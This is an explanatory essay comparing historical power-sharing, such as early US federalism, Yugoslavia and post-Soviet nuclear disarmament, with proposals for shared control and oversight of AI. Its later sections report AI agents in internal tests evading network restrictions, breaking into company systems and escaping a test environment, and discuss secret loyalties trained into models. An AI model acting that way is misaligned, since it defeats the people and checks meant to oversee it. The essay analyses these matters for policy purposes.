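The new central government still couldn't easily overpower the states. In 1789 its army had fewer than a thousand soldiers. When farmers in western Pennsylvania violently resisted a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington had to call up about 13,000 militiamen from four states. But the constitution left open whether a state could leave. Eleven states tried to in 1860 and 1861, and the federation survived only after a war that killed at least 600,000 soldiers.

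Yugoslavia's 1974 constitution required its six republics and the two autonomous provinces within the republic of Serbia to reach a consensus on many federal decisions. Šturanović (2024), in *Federalizam po Ustavu SFRJ iz 1974. godine*, argues that this gave each republic and province a veto and led to deadlock. According to Guzina, they came to see a veto on any question as a basic right, which left the last federal government, under Ante Marković, unable to act with any legitimacy even though he was popular.

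*Nationalism, Regionalism, and the Internal Balance of Power* describes Yugoslavia from the 1960s to 1989 as a balance of power among nine actors: the federal authorities, the republics and the provinces. The balance broke down when some of them lost their independence. By 1989, Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, had allies in charge of Kosovo, Vojvodina and Montenegro. This gave him four of the eight votes in the federal presidency, enough to block decisions but not to pass them. In March 1991 the army's leaders asked the presidency to declare a state of emergency and fell one vote short. In May, Milošević's allies stopped the Croatian member from taking his turn as chair, so the army had no functioning civilian commander when Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the next month. The wars that followed killed more than 100,000 people.

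| Question | United States, 1781–1789 | United States after 1789 | Yugoslavia, 1974–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had armed force? | Mainly the states | A small federal army and large state militias | A federal army and separate territorial forces in the republics |
| Who raised revenue? | The states | The centre and the states separately | The centre, partly through payments from the republics |
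| Who settled disputes? | Temporary panels with no power to enforce their decisions | A permanent Supreme Court | A constitutional court that republics increasingly ignored |
| Could members leave? | The states had declared the union perpetual | Unclear until the Civil War | The constitution mentioned a right to secede but gave no procedure |

The comparison between the first two columns is the most informative, because the rules changed while the states and most of their leaders stayed the same. But the country was also recovering from a war and a depression, so the constitution wasn't the only cause of the improvement. Yugoslavia differed from the United States in much more than its rules. It had very high inflation, and many families remembered mass killings during the Second World War. For decades a single Communist party had settled disputes that the federal institutions couldn't, and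 that party broke up in January 1990. Yugoslavia had plenty of inclusive and dispersive power-sharing, but one-party rule had left it with weak constraints on whoever held power.

### The nuclear weapons the Soviet Union left behind

The Soviet Union was also formally a federation, and when it broke up in December 1991, it left about 30,000 nuclear warheads in several new countries. Ukraine had more than 4,500 of them, the third-largest arsenal in the world. In *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal*, Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) discuss the historian Mariana Budjeryn's account of what happened to them. Pifer took part in the negotiations as an American diplomat.

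Ukraine had the weapons on its territory but couldn't use them, because the system for ordering a launch stayed in Moscow. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked specialists for a button that would block a launch, but this proved infeasible. According to Budjeryn, Kravchuk could veto a launch only if the general who commanded the missiles chose to consult him.

Ukrainian officials, however, told American diplomats that the missiles would be launched only if Kravchuk also gave the order. Retired Russian officers later told Pifer that Ukrainian personnel alone had guarded the stored warheads. According to *Nuclear Weapons and Ukraine*, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus agreed on how to organise joint armed forces but soon disagreed about what "operational" and "administrative" control of the missiles meant.

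The smaller, short-range nuclear weapons worried foreign governments most, because a field commander might have been able to fire one without permission. Nobody seems to have been certain that they all had electronic locks. The new states had agreed to send these weapons to Russia by mid-1992. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, suspended the transfers in February during disputes with Russia over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. But the defence ministry, still heavily under Russian influence, resumed them without the civilian leaders' consent, and the last of the weapons left Ukraine by May.

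That left about 1,900 strategic warheads, 176 intercontinental missiles and 44 bombers. Ukraine wanted security promises, payment for the uranium in the warheads, help with the cost of dismantling the missiles, and a say in where and how the weapons were dismantled. Ukraine, Russia and the United States reached a deal in January 1994. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for destruction and receive reactor fuel in return for their uranium. The United States would pay to eliminate the missiles, their silos and the bombers. In December, Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Budapest Memorandum, which gave Ukraine security assurances. The last warheads reached Russia by June 1996.

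Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their weapons with less bargaining, largely because they had better relations with Russia. But The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb* notes that Kazakhstan argued it should count as a temporary nuclear state, since the Soviet Union had tested its weapons there from 1949. The last warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Belarus in 1996. Within five years, Russia was the only one of the four countries that had inherited strategic nuclear weapons to still have them.

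Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The signatories of the Budapest Memorandum had never specified what would happen if one of them broke it. Many Ukrainians now wonder whether their country should have kept the nuclear weapons.

Ukraine probably couldn't have kept a working arsenal for long without enormous expense. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* points out that Ukraine lacked both operational control and the nuclear fuel industry it would have needed. Pifer adds that if Ukraine had tried to keep the weapons, it would have lost Western aid and close relations with the United States and NATO while its economy was collapsing. But this doesn't restore the value of the promises, because a government considering giving up a weapon today knows that a nuclear power invaded a country whose borders it had promised to respect.

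A broken promise of protection can raise the immediate payment needed in later bargains. Suppose a government values keeping a weapon at 90. Giving it up would bring immediate payments worth 30, and another 100 if promises of protection held. The government should accept if it thinks the promises have more than a 60% chance of holding. If a broken promise elsewhere lowers its estimate to 40%, the others have to offer more than 50 immediately. The fuel Ukraine received and the American money for dismantling were valuable partly because nobody could take them back in 2022.

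### Why AI would be harder to give up

Applying this history to AI is inference, and several conditions that made the Soviet transfers possible would be missing. The most important is that moving a warhead to Russia removed it from Ukraine. If inspectors had found only 95% of Ukraine's 4,500 warheads, about 225 would have remained, which is dangerous but far fewer than before. But a government that hid a single copy of a model's weights would lose almost nothing when inspectors took the rest, because it could make more copies from the one it kept.

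Moscow could also leave missiles in Ukraine for years without giving up control of the warheads, because it kept the launch codes. With AI, possession usually brings control, since anyone who has an ordinary weights file and enough chips can run the model. Developers could partly separate possession from control by encrypting the weights so that they run only on chips that need permission from several parties. This would work only if nobody had already made an unprotected copy.

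Time also helped, because warheads need regular maintenance by specialists and Ukraine's would have become less reliable. An AI model's weights don't wear out, although newer models soon surpass them. A government that secretly kept an old model might therefore gain little in a contest with the leading AI power. But if the model could already help someone make a deadly virus, it would stay just as dangerous until defences improved.

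The strongest parties to the transfers, Washington and Moscow, also agreed that Russia should be the only nuclear successor. The United States and China have no such agreement about who should hold the most powerful AI, and neither is likely to send its weights to the other. Compensation would also be harder, because a government that gave up its model in return for access to a shared one would be relying on the others' promise to keep providing that access.

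Chips are better suited to a deal of this kind. Inspectors can count them, a government that hands them over no longer has them, and a large frontier model is of limited use without them. The hardest part would be finding chips a government never declared.

### How well the evidence supports each feature

Some of these protections have much better evidence than others, though institutional designers often want all of them. The ratings below are judgements about human institutions.

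| Feature | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Courts and rights that bind whoever is in power | Global comparisons, and the larger effects of comprehensive peace agreements | Moderate |
| A joint body with its own revenue | The United States before and after 1789 | Moderate, from few cases |
| Large majorities instead of unanimity | Deadlock under the Articles and in Yugoslavia | Moderate, from few cases |
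| Guaranteed places in government | Some benefit after civil wars, but also a risk of coups | Mixed |
| Regional autonomy | Conflicting results, with a risk of stronger separatist parties | Mixed |
| A clear procedure for leaving | Wars over secession in both federations | Weak |
| Removing weapons in return for immediate benefits | Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan | Strong for warheads |
| Promises of protection with no stated penalty | Ukraine after 2014 | Evidence against relying on them |

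None of the ratings automatically applies to AI. For a jointly run AI project, the equivalent of revenue would be chips and electricity that no single member could cut off. Majority decisions would help the project respond to an attack, but a bloc like Milošević's could capture the votes. The number of formally independent members would therefore matter less than whether they could really refuse the bloc's demands.

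Courts may be the hardest feature of power-sharing to transfer to control over AI. A court can restrain a president because soldiers and officials are willing to obey it instead of him. If AI systems did the work of those soldiers and officials, a ruling would have little effect unless the people or machines running the systems stopped when the court ordered them to.

The evidence about members leaving is weak, but governments that share a model would still have to decide what a departing member can take. It might reasonably ask for its money or chips back. If it could also take a copy of the weights, joint control would turn into separate control the first time a member left.

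## Testing the main proposals for sharing control over AI

Governments and companies have proposed many ways to share control over AI and have begun to try a few. Five questions drawn from the history of states, armies and commons help compare these proposals.

| Question | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Can one holder cause irreversible harm alone? | If ten holders each have a 1% chance of misusing a system, the chance of at least one misuse is almost 10% |
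| Can others see what a holder does and stop it? | Commons mostly succeeded where monitors answered to the users |
| Does the holder depend on the people it affects? | A Congolese rebel group protected villages it could tax and robbed them after losing them |
| Do the parties accept a way to settle disputes? | Somaliland's elders helped end two wars, while Mogadishu's factions had no such forum |
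| Can anyone enforce the rules? | Ukraine gave up its warheads for promises that carried no stated penalty |

The next table answers these questions for five arrangements. The answers are judgements about how each arrangement would probably work with the AI of late 2026.

| Arrangement | Can one holder do irreversible harm? | Can others see and stop it? | Does it depend on those affected? | Is there a way to settle disputes? | Can anyone enforce the rules? |
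|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of weights | Yes, if the model is dangerous enough | Anyone can study the model, but nobody can watch every user | No | Courts, once police find the user | Mostly before release |
| A few licensed companies | Yes, a company's leaders could | Partly, if auditors have full access | Yes, while companies need customers and staff | Courts | Yes, inside one country |
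| Wide access, with weights kept private | Users rarely, owners yes | Owners can stop users, but users can't stop owners | Yes, while owners need customers | Contracts and courts | Easily against users, less easily against owners |
| One joint project | Not if important uses need several approvals | Members can, outsiders mostly can't | On its members, and on the public through them | Only if members agree on one beforehand | Only if no member can seize the system |
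| Rival national projects | Yes, each government could | Partly, through spying, inspection or sabotage | At most on each country's own citizens | Talks only | No |

None of the five proposals does well on every question, and experts take both opposing dangers seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. On average, the experts thought that even if companies and governments took practical precautions, centralised power had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and so did AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. A financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these aren't estimates of permanent disaster. Still, they are a reason to distrust any proposal that deals with only one of the two dangers.

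### Open weights and freedom

Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation, who helps activists use AI, imagines a dissident with one night to plan a protest in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy). If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plans, her government can demand them, and a spy or disloyal employee might steal them. Companies that sell closed models also usually want a payment card, which excludes billions of people. She avoids all of these problems if she runs an open-weight model on her own laptop.

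Gladstein admits that this kind of local AI is still at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone can't run the agents activists need. A large model needs a server, and a dissident who rents one has to trust its owner. So for now, delaying the release of only the most powerful models would reduce her privacy only a little. That will change as small models improve, and privacy will conflict more with safety, because a government that can't monitor dissidents' laptops can't monitor terrorists' laptops either.

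Independence is a separate argument for open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares people who own their AI to yeomen, who farmed their own land, and people who rent it from a company to serfs. A small country has a similar interest in owning a model that no foreign company can switch off, though this independence decreases as the model becomes outdated.

Anthropic, whose critics accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models, denies ever advocating a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. According to *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post in favour of open weights, he supports mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The post argues that the real dispute is about how dangerous a model must be before anyone limits its release, and whether such limits would make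 people safer or just give the biggest laboratories more power.

Testing before release makes particular sense for open weights, because the developer can't correct a mistake afterwards. The testers would have to remove the model's safeguards and train it further on dangerous material, since some users will do the same. A closed model that passes testing with its safeguards on might fail this test.

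### Whether a government could ban a model

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. Much depends on whether a government bans developers from publishing a model, websites and cloud companies from hosting it, or people from using it.

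A ban on publishing model weights is the easiest control to enforce, because only the developer has the weights before publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most plausible chokepoint for a large model that is already public, since running it takes many of them.

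An essay in Tech Policy Press defends bans on hosting. It compares them to gun control, which has improved public safety even though some criminals keep their guns. Anyone who wanted a banned model would need to download it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. This argument is good for a large model that few people have copied, but much weaker once a model has spread. Suppose 10,000 people have a dangerous model and ten of them plan to misuse it. If a ban persuades 9,900 people to delete their copies, the 100 who keep theirs will probably include all ten.

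A ban also has economic costs. Brookings, the Washington research institute, published an argument that banning Chinese open-weight models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, much as American tariffs on Chinese electric cars have raised prices. That may be right for ordinary models, but higher prices would be a small cost of banning a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

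The Chinese government can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, though the American government can't. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that both governments signalled plans in July 2026 to restrict open-weight models. According to CNAS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release.

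Nine days after Reuters revealed that meeting, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warns against reading this as a decision to release everything, because Xi also called for security and controllability in the same speech. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes as a potential shift in policy. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now.

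A foreign start-up that uses Chinese weights to avoid depending on American companies may depend on the Chinese government instead. The start-up can keep the models it already has, but the American and Chinese governments could probably stop most of the world's strongest new open-weight releases. This makes open release less decentralised than download counts suggest.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

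Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks governments should plan for dangerous capabilities to spread. In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that a new capability is very expensive for the first developers to reach it, but the cost then falls until many others can afford it. She calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer" and wants society to use it to build defences.

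An invented example shows why she prefers this to trying to stop the spread. Suppose a capability costs $500 million to develop, and the cost falls fivefold each year, reaching $4 million after three years. A government trying to keep the capability from spreading would have to watch a few giant companies at first, and eventually university departments too. The policing would become more intrusive every year, like the surveillance in Bostrom's vulnerable world, and a single failure could still let the capability spread.

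How defenders should use the buffer depends on the danger. Software companies can use a new model to find and fix flaws before attackers have one as good. To guard against biological threats, governments could monitor sewage for new viruses, stockpile protective equipment and require companies to screen DNA orders. The lag between closed and open-weight models, which is well under a year by most measures, gives a rough idea of how long defenders have.

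Laws that make companies report the capabilities of their internal models could give defenders more time to prepare before open-weight models catch up, without slowing anyone's research. Suppose a laboratory first runs a model with a new capability in January, and an open-weight developer will match it in November. Defenders have ten months to prepare if the laboratory tells them immediately, but only four if it tells nobody until it starts selling the model in July.

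Adaptation buffers help only where people can build a defence in time. If a model helped to design a virus that no vaccine or precaution could contain, ten months of preparation would only delay the disaster. The case for keeping that model's weights private as long as possible would be much stronger. Countries also adapt at different speeds, so a buffer long enough for Britain may be too short for a country with few working laboratories.

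### Keeping the weights and sharing access

A company that keeps its weights private can block a user who tries to make a weapon, but its own leaders can still misuse the model. Forethought therefore recommends sharing access in a way that also limits the company, with different rules for different capabilities.

| Capability | Who should have access, in Forethought's view |
|---|---|
| Weapons research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them |
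| Hacking | First those who protect critical systems, under close monitoring, then more people |
| AI research | Employees on several teams, and auditors |
| Political strategy and general planning | The public if possible, otherwise people from every party, auditors and other independent groups |

If a company can't safely share one of these general skills with the public, Forethought wants trusted outsiders to have the same access to it as the company's executives and the head of state. This standard is demanding, because even a company with a hundred million customers would fail it if those customers used a weaker model than its chief executive did.

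Banning everyone from using a capability can also be dangerous if the ban is easy to evade, because an insider who evades it will have a capability nobody else has. Forethought therefore thinks that no executive should be able to use an unrestricted model alone, and that companies should avoid training unrestricted models where they can.

A company could make secret loyalties harder to create by giving different stages of training to different teams and having several people review the code. It could also compute a digital fingerprint of the weights immediately after training and store copies of the fingerprint in several places. If someone changed the weights later, their fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. But a fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that someone inserted during training, so auditors would also need the training data, the code and its history.

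For armed AI, Forethought suggests requiring several senior officials to approve orders, perhaps with a court able to veto them. It also suggests a remote off-switch that works even if the AI disobeys. Someone would still have to interpret the rules in unclear cases. Training AI to follow a committee's interpretation would be risky, because the committee could then stage a coup. Judges can't do this today, partly because soldiers would ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government.

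A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that some are hard for one person to remove, such as terms in a contract between a company and a government, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. The second claim is plausible but hard to test. Protections against opportunists would do much less against a leader who had planned a coup for years and could weaken them slowly.

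### Who could stop a laboratory

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. *Who Can Say No?* (October 2026) objects that these evaluators can look and warn but can't stop anything. It proposes that every developer publicly answer three questions: who inside can stop a decision, who outside can check and stop it, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. Each answer should include a named person, a date, a number that others can verify, and evidence that somebody has used or tested the power to stop.

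Under this proposal, supervisors would replace the evaluators and work inside the laboratory, as bank supervisors work inside banks. All laboratories would contribute to a fund that pays the supervisors, so no laboratory could cut a critic's pay. The supervisors could block three actions: starting a very large training run, releasing a very capable model, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. A concern would pass from a named manager to the board and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each step.

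Supervisors can do little if their checks always come too late. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but didn't understand its importance until an audit in July. *Who Can Say No?* therefore proposes publishing how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it.

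Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every four months and a proper review takes six. After two years the laboratory has built six models, and a single team has reviewed three. Hiring more teams would clear the backlog, but each review would still end two months after the next model was ready unless reviews became faster or development slowed.

The paper acknowledges that a supervisor may not use the powers it has. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, yet never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A contract would also bind only the laboratories that signed it, so lasting supervision needs a law. The paper discloses that three of its authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives them an interest in the idea. It offers no evidence from AI companies that the idea would work,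 though the comparison with banks is a reasonable reason to try it.

### What already binds anyone

Most of these remedies remain proposals. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
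| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| US review before release | Officially voluntary | Government access to top models up to 30 days early |
| OpenAI's federal framework | Proposal | Compulsory government evaluation without a power to block |
| Shared limits on capability | Proposal | Safeguards before each new level |
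| US–China "guardrails" | Spoken agreement | No published text |
| Britain's Manchester Compact | Proposal for 2027 | Oversight, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use |

The state laws mainly help outsiders see what companies are doing. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's duties apply to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers. A yearly audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures, but the company may release and retire several models between audits.

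Legal definitions can also go out of date. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Duties that depend on this threshold might therefore not apply to some of the most capable models.

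The federal review has had a larger effect. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

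This is the clearest case so far of someone outside an AI company stopping it from selling a model. It shows that even a leading laboratory can't ignore its government. But the arrangement gives a few officials power over every American developer, and outsiders can't easily tell how they use that power. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still keeping the details of the framework secret in early November.

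An official could use this power to keep a dangerous model off the market. But the official could also abuse it to punish a company whose leaders refused to help the president politically, or to gain early access to a capability and then delay everyone else's access. Nothing public suggests that either abuse has happened, but if one did, competitors, courts and legislators might find out too late.

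OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and make the final decision. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would prevent officials from suppressing models in secret, but a reckless company could publish an alarming report and release the model anyway. A government could also understaff CAISI so badly that it missed every deadline.

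OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Companies would benefit from having one set of rules to follow. But keeping state enforcement as well can be safer, even if every enforcer is imperfect, because state officials don't answer to the president and could still act if federal officials protected a favoured company.

A licensing power could have better safeguards. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. In a useful precedent from 1965, the US Supreme Court ruled that a film censor had to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove its case there. Under a similar rule, the government could hold back a dangerous model for a few weeks but would then have to convince a judge. The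 judge would need technical advice from someone who worked for neither the government nor the developer.

### One project under joint control

Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a model for sharing decisions between countries. Under it, Britain and the United States agreed to work together on the atomic bomb and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain gave its consent in July 1945, a month before the bombing of Hiroshima.

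The partnership failed soon afterwards. The bombs and factories were in the United States, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most sharing of nuclear information. Britain gave up its right to consent in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1952. Joint control had depended on a promise by the country that held the weapons, and after it broke down, each country controlled its own. A joint AI project with all its chips and weights in one country would have the same weakness.

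Members could reduce the danger by spreading essential parts of the project among several countries, so that no member could run the model alone. Even then, outsiders might struggle to check the project's models for secret loyalties. The best auditor would be another developer with models nearly as capable, but then the joint project would no longer be the only one building such models.

Forethought therefore recommends a single project only if it is necessary to reduce other risks. If governments set one up, Forethought would prefer a public-private partnership to full nationalisation. Ideally, allied governments would share oversight, and no individual could make major decisions alone. On paper, these conditions answer most of the questions in the table. The Quebec Agreement suggests that the most important question is whether the members could still enforce the conditions after the project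 succeeded.

### Limits that rival laboratories could share

Rival laboratories can agree on limits without merging. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also praise competition because it helps keep power from concentrating, so they want to slow the laboratories without merging them.

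They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist recommends in Pachocki (2026), *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

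A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. Developers would have to test their models on the same text and allow for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. For example, a perplexity of 9 on two-word tokens is equivalent to 3 on single words.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's scores and offering to collaborate on shared measures. But Kaplan thinks limiting models by perplexity has serious drawbacks. Perplexity leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which account for much of a modern model's ability. Developers could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

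Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at 52% of the speed of the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behaved similarly, a fixed limit could still slow progress, but at most by about half. A year's progress would then take almost two years, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 2.9 years. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over fully, since developers who couldn't lower perplexity would put more effort into everything else.

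Halving the pace would still give supervisors and defenders valuable time. The larger problem is enforcement. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Each laboratory would be relying on its rivals to report their scores honestly, including those of secret internal models.

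A laboratory can pause work on its own for a short time. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment, and says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A longer pause would be harder for one laboratory to sustain alone. *Who Can Say No?* suggests making binding limits take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed, as many treaties do. This would protect the first to sign from being bound alone, but an important laboratory could still refuse, and the limits would then slow only its competitors.

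### Agreements between rival governments

Governments could enforce limits on their own laboratories, but it would be hard for anyone to enforce limits on the governments themselves. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

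The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Donald Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement released after the talks.

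These agreements have no text that anyone could violate. A general who approved a hundred targets an hour on an AI system's advice would technically be taking part in the decisions. The incident channel may be more useful in the near term, because each government could tell the other that a failure was an accident before the other mistook it for an attack. This matters most if both are prepared to sabotage each other's projects, as under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But the channel can prevent a crisis only if each side believes what the other tells it.

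Stronger agreements between rivals are possible. *Who Can Say No?* cites the 1987 treaty that let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's missile sites. But counting missiles is much easier than finding out what thousands of chips are computing.

Britain wants to involve more countries. In his statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham said nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a Manchester Compact on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

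The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could reach the governments that matter most. But the group works by consensus, and its declarations aren't legally binding. If each of its 21 members independently had a 95% chance of accepting a strict rule, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 34%, so negotiators will be tempted to make the rules vague. Britain doesn't yet have a dedicated AI law either. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before the bill that a parliamentary committee requested in September.

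Incident disclosure is probably the easiest part of the compact to make binding. California already requires it and New York soon will, so other governments could copy an existing rule. A company that reports an escaped agent to one regulator would also lose little by telling the others. Independent checks with the power to stop a project will be much harder to agree on, because each government would have to let foreigners block something it considered vital to its security.
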